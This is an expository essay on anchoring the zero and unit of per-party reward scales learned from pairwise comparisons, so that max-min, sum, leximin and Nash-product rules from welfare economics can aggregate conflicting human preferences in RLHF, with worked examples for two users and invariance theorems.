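# Anchoring reward scales for egalitarian aggregation of human preferences

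## Why rewards learned from comparisons cannot show who is worst off

Egalitarian aggregation is a way to choose one behaviour for an AI system when the people it serves disagree. The developer judges each available behaviour by how good it is for whoever it serves worst, then picks the behaviour that does best on that measure. The idea is old in welfare economics, and it has become a practical question in machine learning because developers now shape language models with the conflicting judgements of large numbers of people. Applying it requires a separate set of scores, called rewards, for each party, where a party is any person or group whose scores are kept separate until the developer combines them. A reward is a number that represents how good a response is for one party, and it usually comes from that party's own judgements of the form "A is better than B".

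To find the worst-served party, the developer has to compare rewards across parties. A reading of 50 on a Fahrenheit thermometer is colder than a reading of 20 on a Celsius one, but nobody could tell this from the two numbers without knowing where each scale puts its zero and how large its degrees are. Comparing rewards likewise requires a zero point, from which to count a party's gains and losses, and a unit, which is the size of one step on the party's scale. An anchor is anything that ties the zero or the unit of one party's scale to the scales of the others. Because of how developers obtain them, rewards learned in the usual way have no zero, and their unit rests on an assumption.

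### How preference training works

Developers use preference training to adjust a language model to human judgements. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It comes after the model has learned to predict text from a large corpus and, usually, after developers have fine-tuned it on sample answers. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that sample answers are not enough, because they are expensive to write and because there is no single correct answer to imitate for qualities such as tone or politeness. Choosing between two responses is often much easier than writing an ideal one.

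So each annotator sees a prompt with two responses and marks the better one. In an example Liu and colleagues take from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many language models, someone asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and warns that its information may be out of date, and the person prefers the second answer. A comparison like this doesn't record how much better the preferred answer was, or whether the person thought either answer was good.

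The developer then fits a reward model to the comparisons, usually by taking a language model and replacing its final layer, which predicts words, with one that produces a single number. Training adjusts the network until the preferred response in each pair tends to get a higher number than the rejected one. The fitted model can score responses that no annotator has seen.

Last comes the training of the language model itself, which at this stage goes by the name of the policy: for each prompt $x$ it gives every possible response $y$ a probability $\pi(y\mid x)$. The developer looks for the policy that solves

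$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\, r(x,y)\;-\;\tau\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The first term is the average reward. The second penalizes the policy for differing from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the reference policy, which is the model before preference training. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, weighted by $\tau$. Without the penalty, the policy can learn to produce text unlike anything in the comparisons. The reward model's scores are unreliable on such text, so poor responses can receive high rewards.

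This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take as their starting point:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\tau}.$$

The term $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. The trained policy shifts the reference policy's probabilities towards responses with high rewards. Rafailov and colleagues use the formula to train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, a method known as DPO. DPO relies on the same account of how people choose, so what follows applies to it too.

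The standard procedure uses one reward function for everyone. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, list among the field's unstated presumptions the idea that one model can represent many users "by aggregating and comparing individual utilities". The underlying statistics treat people as noisy observers of a common truth. Micha (2025) argues in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that this is wrong when people differ over values. According to Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, the field has worked almost exclusively on how well rewards generalize to new responses and has neglected how to combine the judgments of evaluators who disagree.

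The natural fix is to record which party made each comparison and fit a separate reward for each party. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) does this, then applies an explicit rule to the separate rewards to choose one policy for everyone. Separate rewards preserve the parties' disagreement, but they also expose a gap in the data that a single reward function hides, which is that the comparisons don't show which party is worst off.

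### The missing zero

Nearly all of this work rests on a model of choice that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write $r_i(x,y)$ for the reward of response $y$ to prompt $x$ on party $i$'s scale. The Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that party $i$ prefers $y$ to another response $y'$ as

$$P_i(y\succ y'\mid x)=\frac{e^{r_i(x,y)}}{e^{r_i(x,y)}+e^{r_i(x,y')}}=\sigma\big(r_i(x,y)-r_i(x,y')\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

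Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A reward gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response about a 73 per cent chance of winning, and a gap of 2 about 88 per cent. Fitting the model means finding the rewards that make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

Now add a constant $c_i(x)$ to all of party $i$'s rewards on prompt $x$. The constant can be any number, and it can differ from one prompt to the next. The predicted probability becomes

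$$\frac{e^{r_i(x,y)+c_i(x)}}{e^{r_i(x,y)+c_i(x)}+e^{r_i(x,y')+c_i(x)}}=\frac{e^{c_i(x)}\,e^{r_i(x,y)}}{e^{c_i(x)}\big(e^{r_i(x,y)}+e^{r_i(x,y')}\big)}=P_i(y\succ y'\mid x).$$

The factor $e^{c_i(x)}$ cancels, leaving the prediction unchanged. This holds for every pair of responses, so the shifted and unshifted rewards fit any set of comparisons equally well, and collecting more comparisons does not help. Asking for longer rankings does not help either. Rafailov and colleagues prove the same result for the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings of any length.

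For a single reward function the gap is harmless, which may be why practitioners seldom worry about it. Substituting $r(x,y)+c(x)$ into the formula for the trained policy puts the factor $e^{c(x)/\tau}$ in both the numerator and $Z(x)$, so it cancels again. Rafailov and colleagues conclude that any reward function from the family will do, since all of them lead to the same policy. Earlier work had used this freedom to shift rewards so that they average zero on each prompt, which steadies training without changing which policy is best. But shifting the rewards of several parties separately in this way amounts to claiming that all the parties are equally well off on average over the responses in the dataset, which no comparison supports.

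*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) treats a data source as good enough for a given use if any two reward functions that would produce the same data also lead to the same result in that use. Comparisons meet this condition for training one policy on one reward, but not for determining which of two parties has the lower reward, because shifting one party's scale far enough reverses the answer without changing the data.

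### A unit by assumption

The shift leaves the differences between rewards unchanged, but the size of a difference means the same for everyone only if everyone chooses with the same amount of noise.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains the assumptions behind the Bradley–Terry formula. A person's liking for a response at a given moment is its reward plus a random disturbance, and the person picks the response they like more. The formula follows when the disturbances have a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, with a spread that the modeller fixes beforehand. That spread sets the unit of reward: when two responses differ by one unit, a person picks the better one about 73 times in 100.

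Suppose instead that people differ in how steadily they choose. The usual way to allow for this is a factor $\beta_i$ for each party:

$$P_i(y\succ y'\mid x)=\sigma\big(\beta_i\,[\,r_i(x,y)-r_i(x,y')\,]\big).$$

A party with $\beta_i=0$ chooses between responses with equal probability, and a larger $\beta_i$ means its choices follow the rewards more closely. The formula depends only on the product of $\beta_i$ and the reward gap, so doubling all of party $i$'s rewards and halving its $\beta_i$ leaves every prediction unchanged. A party that picks its favourite 92 times in 100 may have more at stake than one that does so 88 times in 100, or it may have read the responses more carefully. Liu and colleagues list expertise, attention and consistency among the ways annotators differ, and any of these could explain the difference in how often the two parties pick their favourites.

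Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, face the same ambiguity when they estimate the reliability of paid crowdworkers. They settle it by convention, rescaling the rewards to a standard size after each round of fitting and adjusting the $\beta$ values to match. This does little harm in their model because all workers judge the same underlying rewards, which provide a common scale for comparing the workers' consistency. When each party has its own rewards, there is no common scale, and the standard size becomes another assumption about how the parties compare.

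Skalse and colleagues point out that, under these models, noisy choices carry more information than perfect ones. Someone who picks $y$ over $y'$ every time reveals which they prefer, but not by how much. If they sometimes pick $y'$ instead, how often they do so reveals the size of the gap, but only if the noise has exactly the form the model assumes. Using choice noise as a unit of welfare is therefore a substantive commitment, even when someone makes it implicitly by using the standard formula.

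Still, a developer who assumes equal noise gets a common unit. The assumption does not give a common zero point, because the offset $c_i(x)$ cancels whatever the value of $\beta_i$.

### Two rules and one example

What the missing zero does to a decision depends on the rule that combines the parties. Let $V_i(\pi)$ be party $i$'s average reward under policy $\pi$, taken over prompts and responses. The sum rule and the max-min rule are

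$$\text{sum rule:}\;\; \max_{\pi}\sum_i V_i(\pi),\qquad\qquad \text{max-min rule:}\;\; \max_{\pi}\,\min_i V_i(\pi).$$

The sum rule, which is utilitarian, picks the policy with the highest total value, which is also the highest average when the number of parties is fixed. Under this rule, a loss for one party is acceptable whenever others gain more. The max-min rule, the basic egalitarian rule, picks the policy that makes the lowest value held by any party as high as possible. Chakraborty and colleagues brought this rule to language models in 2024 under the name MaxMin-RLHF.

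Shifting party $i$'s rewards by $c_i(x)$ raises $V_i(\pi)$ by the average of $c_i(x)$ over prompts, which is the same for every policy. Under the sum rule, this adds the same constant to every policy's total, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. (The sum rule does depend on units, because stretching one party's scale gives that party more weight.) Under the max-min rule, the shift can change which party has the lowest value, and therefore whose interests decide the outcome.

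In a simple example, Ana and Ben share an assistant that can answer a certain prompt with response A, B or C. Ana values the three at 2, 1 and 0, and Ben values them at 0, 1 and 2.5. Both choose with the same noise, so their values are in the same units. The developer must choose a single response for both.

| Rewards (Ana, Ben) | A | B | C | Max-min picks | Sum picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As given | 2, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 2.5 | B | C |
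| Add 2 to all of Ben's | 2, 2 | 1, 3 | 0, 4.5 | A | C |
| Add 3 to all of Ana's | 5, 0 | 4, 1 | 3, 2.5 | C | C |

With the original rewards, A gives Ben 0, C gives Ana 0, and B gives each of them 1, so max-min picks B. If we add 2 to all of Ben's rewards, the lowest values are 2 under A, 1 under B and 0 under C, and max-min picks A, Ana's favourite. If we instead add 3 to all of Ana's original rewards, the lowest values are 0, 1 and 2.5, and max-min picks C, Ben's favourite. The sum rule picks C in all three cases, by half a unit.

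All three rows give the same choice probabilities. Ana prefers A to B with a probability of 73 per cent and A to C with 88 per cent, and Ben prefers C to A with 92 per cent. Even a million choices from each of them would give a developer no evidence for one row over another. But max-min selects a different response in each row, so each of the three responses is selected in one of them.

Only the shift in Ben's scale relative to Ana's affects the choice, since raising both scales by the same amount raises every minimum equally. Max-min picks B when this relative shift is between −1 and +1, A when it is above +1, and C when it is below −1. An anchor can therefore be useful without being exact; here, an error of less than one unit would not change the decision. But a large enough error turns the egalitarian rule into something close to its opposite, because the choice then depends on only one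 person's rewards. In the bottom row, Ben has the lower reward whatever the developer picks, so the rule selects his favourite. In the middle row, Ana's reward is never higher than Ben's, so it selects hers.

The requirement that the developer choose a single response affects the result. Choosing at random, with probability 5/9 for A and 4/9 for C, would give Ana and Ben an expected reward of about 1.1 each on the rewards as given, slightly better than B. But the best probabilities would still depend on the offset, and in the middle row A would be chosen every time.

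Comparisons leave a constant in the reward undetermined, so published methods have to choose one. Some papers state their choice openly. Zhong and colleagues, for example, note that their constant cancels from every comparison but may still change which policy maximises welfare.

Going back to fitting one reward model to everyone's comparisons does not avoid the problem, because the fitting procedure then sets the relative weights of Ana's and Ben's judgements without anyone having to state them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the standard procedure amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) show in *The Sign Estimator* that, for normally distributed data, the procedure discounts the people whose preferences are strongest and most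 consistent. If Ana and Ben compared every pair equally often, the single model would rank C first, A second and B, the compromise, last.

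## Choose the aggregation rule and list the comparisons it needs

The developer could shift Ana's or Ben's scale by any amount without changing which response the sum rule picked, but some shifts changed the max-min rule's choice. In the 1970s welfare economists turned this kind of check into a general test. A developer can use it to find out which comparisons between parties a given rule needs, or which rules a given kind of data can support.

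### The invariance test

The test grew out of Amartya Sen's 1970 book *Collective Choice and Social Welfare*. Kenneth Arrow had asked how a society could combine its members' rankings of the options into one. Sen replaced each ranking with a set of numbers, which can carry more information, and then limited how much of that information a rule may use. In *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice*, Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999) explain that a rule must rank the options identically for any two equivalent sets of numbers. Two sets are equivalent if one is a rescaling of the other and the available information gives no reason to prefer either. The three rows of rewards for Ana and Ben were equivalent because they all predicted the same choices. Max-min picked a different response in each row, so it fails the test.

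Let $u=(u_1,\dots,u_n)$ be the parties' values for one option, which may be a response or a whole policy, and let $v$ be their values for another. A rule passes if

$$u \succsim v \iff \big(\phi_1(u_1),\dots,\phi_n(u_n)\big)\succsim\big(\phi_1(v_1),\dots,\phi_n(v_n)\big)$$

for every list of rescalings $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_n$ consistent with the data, where $\succsim$ means "at least as good overall". What the values measure is a separate choice, which the test leaves open.

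This formula assumes that only the parties' values affect the ranking. *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004) traces that assumption to three conditions. The rule must produce a ranking whatever values the parties have. It must treat two options as equally good if each party values them equally. And its ranking of two options may depend only on the parties' values for those two, which is called independence of irrelevant alternatives.

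Kevin Roberts argued in 1980 that the Pareto condition, which ranks an option higher if it is better for every party, can replace the second condition. Anything outside the values, such as the accuracy of an answer, can then only break ties. In *Roberts' Weak Welfarism Theorem*, Hammond (2020) found a counterexample to Roberts's original version of the theorem and repaired the theorem with a slightly stronger continuity condition.

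*Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 2002) catalogues the permitted rescalings, which depend on what the parties' scales have in common. In the table, $a$ can be any number and $b$ any positive number. A subscript $i$ means that the number or function can differ between parties. Leximin is the max-min rule with ties broken by the second worst-off party, then the third, and so on. The Nash product rule multiplies the parties' gains above their zero points.

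| What is known | Permitted rescalings | Sum | Max-min and leximin | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each party's order of the options | $\phi_i(u_i)$, any increasing function | No | No | No |
| Sizes of gaps within each party's scale | $a_i+b_iu_i$ | No | No | No |
| The same, with a common unit | $a_i+b\,u_i$ | Yes | No | No |
| Order of levels across parties | $\phi(u_i)$, one increasing function for all | No | Yes | No |
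| Levels and units across parties (full comparability) | $a+b\,u_i$ | Yes | Yes | No |
| Each party's zero, with free units | $b_iu_i$ | No | No | Yes, for positive gains |
| Each party's zero and a common unit | $b\,u_i$ | Yes | Yes | Yes, for positive gains |

Rewards fitted with the Bradley–Terry model belong in the third row if every party chooses with the same amount of noise. Without that assumption they belong in the second, where none of these rules is usable. (Sen also studied partial comparability, in which the data confine the relative units to a range.)

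### Why precise measurement of each party is not enough

Arrow's impossibility theorem concerns the first row. If a rule works for all possible preferences, satisfies independence and respects the Pareto condition, it is a dictatorship, meaning that one party's strict preference always prevails. Rankings do not show how much anyone cares, but Sen proved that the result still holds when the rule also uses the sizes of the gaps within each party's scale, as long as there is no comparison between parties.

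When the rule compares two options, independence leaves it with only two numbers per party. If Ana's values for the options are 0 and 1, some choice of $a$ and $b$ turns them into 0 and 1,000, and another turns them into 5 and 5.01, so the size of the gap carries no information. Roberts (2006) points out in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* that a gap is informative only when compared with another gap on the same scale. That comparison requires at least three options, and independence doesn't let the rule use a third.

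The two-party case shows why one party ends up in charge. Suppose Ana prefers the first of two options and Ben the second. Every disagreement of this form is a permitted rescaling of every other, so the rule must settle them all for Ana, all for Ben, or all as ties. Ties are impossible. If the values (1, 0) tied with (0, 1), then (2, 0.5) would also tie with (0, 1), and therefore with (1, 0), even though (2, 0.5) is better than (1, 0) for both of them. So either Ana wins every disagreement or Ben does.

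A developer who fits a separate reward model to each group and assumes nothing about noise is in this position. Even if the models predicted every group's choices perfectly, no rule would satisfy the three conditions and treat the groups alike.

### What a common unit supports

A common unit removes the impossibility, but the sum rule is then the only impartial rule. D'Aspremont and Gevers (1977) proved in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* that when the unit is common and each party's zero is arbitrary, only the sum rule satisfies independence, anonymity and a stronger Pareto condition. This condition ranks an option higher if it is better for some party and worse for none. Anonymity means that swapping the parties' names makes no difference. Without anonymity, the permissible rules are essentially weighted sums.

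They adapted their proof from one by John Milnor, and a small example shows how it works. Suppose three parties assign two policies the values (5, 1, 3) and (2, 3, 4), which both total 9. Anonymity lets us put each list in ascending order, giving (1, 3, 5) and (2, 3, 4). Since every party's zero is arbitrary, we can also subtract any number from one party's values under both policies. Subtracting the smaller number in each position leaves (0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0). In ascending order these are the same list, so the original policies must be equally good. The same steps work for any two policies with equal totals. If one total is higher, we lower each party's value under that policy by the same amount until the totals match. The lowered version ties with the other policy, and the original is better for everyone than the lowered version, so by the Pareto condition the original ranks above the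 other policy.

Comparison data, together with the usual assumption about noise, can support an impartial rule, but that rule does not take into account who is worst off, which is awkward for someone who wants an egalitarian rule.

Even the sum rule needs more than a ranking of gains and losses. Suppose that moving from B to A helps Ana more than it hurts either Ben or Cleo. This does not settle whether her gain exceeds their combined losses. Roberts shows that if a rule can use only the order of the gains and losses between the two options being compared, the only possible sum rule counts two parties equally and ignores everybody else. Other options can supply the missing measurement. If moving from B to some option C would help Ben exactly as much as moving from B to A hurts Cleo, then the difference between C and A on Ben's scale equals the two losses combined, and the developer can compare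 it with Ana's gain.

### What common levels support

If the developer can instead tell who is better off than whom but cannot compare the sizes of gains, max-min works, although it often leaves policies tied. If one policy gives three parties (1, 2, 9) and another gives them (1, 3, 4), the worst-off party has 1 either way. Leximin then compares the second worst-off party and picks the second policy, because 3 is more than 2.

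D'Aspremont and Gevers also characterised leximin. They kept independence, anonymity and the stronger Pareto condition, and added two requirements. Parties who are indifferent between all the options should not influence the ranking, and the rule should not be leximin's mirror image, which favours the best-off. When only levels are comparable, leximin is the only rule that satisfies all these conditions.

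The sum rule satisfies all of these conditions except the one about information. The choice between the sum rule and leximin, usually treated as a moral disagreement, here depends on which comparisons a rule may use. D'Aspremont and Gevers did not recommend leximin on the grounds that it needs less information, because they considered that advantage illusory once any comparisons between people are admissible.

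The argument behind the theorem resembles the one about dictatorship. Suppose one party is worse off than another under both options, and switching from one option to the other would raise the worse-off party from 1 to 2 and lower the better-off party from 10 to 9. Applying the same increasing function to both scales can turn this into a rise from 1 to 1.01 and a fall from 1,000 to 5. A rule that can use only the order of the levels must treat the two cases alike, so it must favor the worse-off party in both or the better-off party in both.

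Critics of max-min object that it lets a tiny gain for the worst-off outweigh enormous losses for everyone else. The theorem shows that this extremism comes partly from the lack of a common unit, without which a rule cannot treat a tiny gain differently from a large one. But the lack of a common unit does not by itself force a rule to favour the worst-off. Blackorby and Bossert report that if we require continuity, return to the original Pareto condition (better for every party), and drop both the condition about indifferent parties and the ban on favouring the best-off, the permissible rules are those that always follow the party at some fixed rank. One such rule maximises the value of the median party.

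### Full comparability and its blind spots

A developer who can compare both levels and units can use rules that lie between the sum and max-min. D'Aspremont and Gevers describe one family, the generalised Gini rules, which rank the parties from worst-off to best-off and give worse-off parties at least as much weight as better-off ones. With the original rewards for Ana and Ben, a weight of 2/3 on whoever is worse off and 1/3 on the other gives A a score of 0.67, B a score of 1 and C a score of 0.83. B wins whenever the weight on the worse-off party is above 0.6, and C wins when it is between 0.5 and 0.6. Unlike the sum rule and leximin, these rules generally allow a party that is indifferent between the options to affect the outcome, because its presence can change the others' ranks.

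Roberts, whose theorems helped to build this approach, later argued that full comparability provides less information than economists tend to think. Adding the same constant to everybody's values leaves all comparisons of levels and gains unchanged, so a rule based on those comparisons can't take into account whether a society is in abject poverty or has unlimited riches. For an assistant, the corresponding difference is whether the responses are dreadful or excellent for everyone. A developer might reasonably want to protect the worst-served party while responses are bad and maximise the total once they are good enough, but full comparability doesn't define that threshold.

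Roberts's other complaint is that the permitted rescalings prevent a rule from becoming more averse to inequality as inequality grows. Suppose a rule treats the values (10, 10) and (8, 14) as equally good. Halving or doubling the distances from 10 is permitted, so (9, 12) and (6, 18) must also be as good as (10, 10). In each case the second person gains two units for every unit the first one loses, and the rule must apply that rate of exchange however far apart the two people are. This matters only to people who want something between the sum rule and always putting the worst-off first, and Roberts thinks they need a yardstick that is independent of the comparisons between people.

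With a known zero and a common unit, an aggregation rule can give losses below zero more weight than gains above it, which amounts to protecting a floor.

### A known zero with free units

A known zero is useful even without a common unit. Suppose getting no answer is worth −1 on both Ana's and Ben's original scales. Relative to no answer, responses A, B and C give Ana gains of 3, 2 and 1, and Ben gains of 1, 2 and 3.5.

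| Gains over no answer (Ana, Ben) | A | B | C | Product picks | Max-min picks | Sum picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As given | 3, 1 | 2, 2 | 1, 3.5 | B | B | C |
| Ben's unit ten times smaller | 3, 10 | 2, 20 | 1, 35 | B | A | C |
| Ana's unit ten times smaller | 30, 1 | 20, 2 | 10, 3.5 | B | C | A |

The products in the first row are 3, 4 and 3.5. Changing one person's unit multiplies all three by the same number, so B still has the largest product. Max-min's choice can change with the units, even though everyone agrees where zero is. If one person's numbers are made ten times larger, the other person always has the lower value, so max-min picks that other person's favourite.

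The product depends on percentage changes in each person's gain. Moving from B to A raises Ana's gain by half and cuts Ben's by half, and 1.5 × 0.5 is less than 1, so the move lowers the product. An extra unit counts for more when it goes to someone who has less, which gives the rule an egalitarian tendency without requiring a judgement about who is worse off.

D'Aspremont and Gevers show that the product rule is the only one that works for positive gains with arbitrary units. Since $\ln(b_iu_i)=\ln b_i+\ln u_i$, changing the unit of a gain adds a constant to its logarithm. The theorem about the sum rule therefore applies to the logarithms, and the option with the highest sum of logarithms also has the highest product. The result requires continuity and the stronger Pareto condition, and anonymity makes the weights equal.

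The developer has to locate the zero on each party's scale, for instance by finding the value of a particular response, because knowing only that the zeros coincide isn't enough. D'Aspremont and Gevers prove that a common but unknown zero with free units is no better than no comparisons at all. Suppose we add 1 to both Ana's and Ben's values, double Ana's, subtract 1 from both and halve Ana's. Each step is permissible, but together they raise Ana's values by one half and leave Ben's unchanged. Repeating them produces any offset we like.

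The restriction to positive gains is serious because some responses, such as dangerous medical advice, are surely worse than no answer. Under the product rule, two losses multiply to a positive number, and a single gain of zero makes the whole product zero. *Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities* (Weymark and Tsui, 1997) proves that if values can be negative as well as positive, the only continuous rules that respect the Pareto condition are dictatorships. *Strong dictatorship via ratio-scale measurable utilities* (Nebel, 2023) gives a simpler proof. A developer who uses the product rule must therefore either exclude any policy that leaves a party below zero on average or choose a lower zero.

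### Choosing a zero that does not move

Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura took the second course in 1979, proposing the Nash product as a rule for whole societies. They measured everyone's gains from a state that is among the worst imaginable for all, which keeps the gains positive. However, differences between realistic options then become tiny percentages of those gains. If the worst state is worth −100 to both Ana and Ben, the products for A, B and C are 10,200, 10,201 and 10,250, and the rule picks C, as the sum rule does. When the zero is very distant, the product behaves like a weighted sum in which a party's weight shrinks as its distance from the worst state grows. Putting Ben's worst state at −200 and leaving Ana's at −100 would make A the winner. The choice therefore depends heavily on how bad each person would find a catastrophe that no assistant is likely to cause.

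Setting each party's zero at the worst response on offer avoids such speculation, but it lets a response nobody would choose change the result. With A, B and C on offer, Ana's zero is C and Ben's is A. The gains from A, B and C are then (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2.5), and both the product and max-min pick B. Adding a response D, which Ana values at −1 and Ben at −3, moves both zeros to D because both think it the worst of the four. The gains from A, B and C become (3, 3), (2, 4) and (1, 5.5), and both rules switch to A.

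This is a failure of independence of irrelevant alternatives. Arrow made the same objection to rescaling everyone's values to run from 0 for the worst option to 1 for the best. D'Aspremont and Gevers think the objection loses its force if the worst imaginable outcome is itself among the options, because new options then cannot move the zero. Strictly speaking, any reference option breaks independence, since the ranking of A and B comes to depend on what people think of a third option. The violation is mild if the reference stays fixed. If the zero comes from whichever responses are in a dataset, collecting more responses can change which policy wins, even if everyone dislikes the new responses.

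Breaking independence is sometimes reasonable. Roberts defends using other options to estimate values that the data leave open, and cites the Borda count, the voting rule that standard reward modelling amounts to. Treating each step in a ranking as equally large is a sensible guess for someone who wants the highest total but knows only people's rankings. But the Borda count is a poor guide to fairness. In an example from d'Aspremont and Gevers, three selfish people share a cake, and in every available division the first gets less than a third while the other two split the rest equally. A division scores higher the less it gives the first person, because two of the three people prefer it.

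### Averages over prompts need more

Max-min needs only the order of levels when the developer is choosing one response to one prompt. Training a policy requires more, because the developer compares averages. Suppose a policy gives Ana rewards of 0 and 9 on two prompts and gives Ben 4 on both. Ana's average is 4.5 and Ben's is 4, so Ben is worse off. Taking the square root of every reward keeps the levels in the same order, but Ana's average becomes 1.5 and Ben's becomes 2, so Ana is now worse off. A max-min rule for averages therefore needs full comparability, meaning a common zero and common units on scales where equal steps mean equal amounts.

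The max-min rule for policies takes each party's average over all prompts and then looks for the lowest. A developer could instead find the worst-served party on each prompt and then average those minimums. With $r_i(x,\pi)$ for party $i$'s average reward on prompt $x$ under policy $\pi$, the two objectives are

$$\min_i\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[r_i(x,\pi)\big]\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}_x\big[\min_i r_i(x,\pi)\big].$$

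The second is never higher than the first. Welfare economists know the issue from choices under risk, where it matters whether one combines people's outcomes before or after averaging over chance. D'Aspremont and Gevers discuss an example, originally Peter Diamond's, in which a coin toss settles who receives a benefit. With two equally common prompts in place of heads and tails, it looks like this:

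| Policy | Prompt 1 (Ana, Ben) | Prompt 2 (Ana, Ben) | Minimum of averages | Average of minimums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always favour Ana | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Take turns | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Serve both or neither | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The average of minimums gives taking turns a score no higher than always favouring Ana, though many people would care about the difference. The minimum of averages has a similar problem, because it scores taking turns as highly as a policy that never leaves one person behind the other.

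Whether good service on one prompt can make up for bad service on another depends on who the parties are. If Ana is one person who uses the assistant every day, her gains and losses can reasonably offset each other. If "Ana" stands for a group of a million people, those who ask about medication may not be those who ask for recipes, and a good average can hide bad treatment of the people asking about medication. Taking the minimum within each prompt would reveal this, but it would also force a compromise on every divisive question. Ana and Ben would get B each time, although mixing A and C serves both of them slightly better on average.

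The average of minimums also needs an anchor that is right on each prompt, whereas the minimum of averages can use one that is right only on average. Comparison data leave a separate offset undetermined for every party and every prompt, but only a party's average offset affects its average reward. Suppose the developer's estimate of Ben's offset is 2 too high on half the prompts and 2 too low on the other half. The errors cancel in his average. If the developer instead takes the minimum within each prompt, and every prompt offers the same choice between A, B and C, the errors lead to A on the first half and C on the second, and never to B.

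## Decide what the common scale is meant to measure

An anchor that puts Ana's and Ben's rewards on one scale implies a claim about which of them is better off. The invariance test shows a developer which claims of this kind a rule depends on, but not what would make them true. Until the developer decides that, nobody can tell whether an anchor is good. The decision also affects what data to collect, because measuring feelings requires different questions from measuring resources.

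### Robbins and the sceptics

Early in the twentieth century, economists such as Arthur Pigou compared people freely. They reasoned that because extra money matters less to a person as she gets richer, it matters less to a rich person than to a poor one, and so a progressive income tax raises total welfare. As the Mises Institute's *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics* recounts, Lionel Robbins objected that this argument rests on comparing the two people. The way one person's interest in money changes as she gets richer does not show how it compares with anyone else's. William Stanley Jevons had made a similar point, quoted in Narens and Luce (1983), that he could see no means of comparing the feeling in one mind with the feeling in another. Robbins concluded that such comparisons are value judgements, not findings of economics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's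 *Social Choice Theory* lists him among the influences on Arrow, who wrote that comparing people's utilities "has no meaning".

Preference data bear Robbins out. As *Two Platitudes about Interpersonal Comparisons* points out, choice behaviour alone can't settle whose preference is stronger.

The main objection to calling comparisons between people meaningless is that some of them seem plainly true. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Aggregating extended preferences*, start from the observation that Queen Victoria was better off than an average Roman slave, and that the gap between them was larger than the gap between a child with an extra scoop of ice cream and a child without one. It counts against a theory if it makes these claims meaningless. But we are most confident about enormous gaps, and two answers to a question about a recipe seldom leave people that far apart in well-being.

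Roberts distinguishes a theoretical limit on what comparisons can mean from a practical limit on the information available. Sceptics tend to confuse the two. The developer should give up the max-min rule if comparisons are meaningless, but can try to estimate them if they are only hard to obtain. For Ana and Ben, an estimate within one unit was good enough.

### Imagining another person's life

John Harsanyi, and later Arrow himself, tried to base the missing comparisons between people on a wider kind of preference. People can imagine living in someone else's circumstances with that person's tastes, abilities and values, and they can prefer one such life to another. Philosophers call these extended preferences, and Arrow called the exercise extended sympathy. If you would rather be Ana with response A than Ben with response A, you have ranked the positions of two different people.

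You may prefer Ana's position to Ben's while someone else prefers Ben's. Broome (1993) points out in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference* that your preference shows, at most, that Ana's position would be better for you. To conclude that Ana is better off than Ben, we would need people's extended preferences to agree.

Harsanyi argued that a single utility function should cover everyone if the description of a life includes all the causes of a person's preferences, such as biology and upbringing. His reason was that anyone subject to exactly the same causes would have the same preferences. Arrow made a similar suggestion in 1977, writing that "everyone should have the same utility function" once the list of goods includes the ability to enjoy wine as well as the wine.

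Broome's reply is that such a function mixes up what people have preferences about with what causes their preferences. Suppose people come to value comfort $c$ more, relative to excitement $e$, as their age $t$ increases. Either of these formulas represents their preferences:

$$U=\tfrac{t}{100}\log c+\Big(1-\tfrac{t}{100}\Big)\log e,\qquad V=\log c+\Big(\tfrac{100}{t}-1\Big)\log e.$$

At any given age, $V$ is just $U$ multiplied by $100/t$, so the two formulas rank combinations of comfort and excitement identically. But suppose a 25-year-old and a 50-year-old each have 60 units of comfort and 40 of excitement. With natural logarithms, $U$ is 3.79 for the younger person and 3.89 for the older one, so the older person looks better off. $V$ is 15.2 for the younger and 7.8 for the older, so the younger person looks better off. People's choices between comfort and excitement can't show which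 formula is right, because age enters both formulas only as a cause. Harsanyi's function is the same for everyone, but it represents many different rankings of lives, one for each setting of the causes.

Broome also doubts that people do in fact agree. He would rather be an academic, with an academic's characteristics and terms, than a financial adviser on a financial adviser's terms, and he expects a financial adviser to prefer the reverse.

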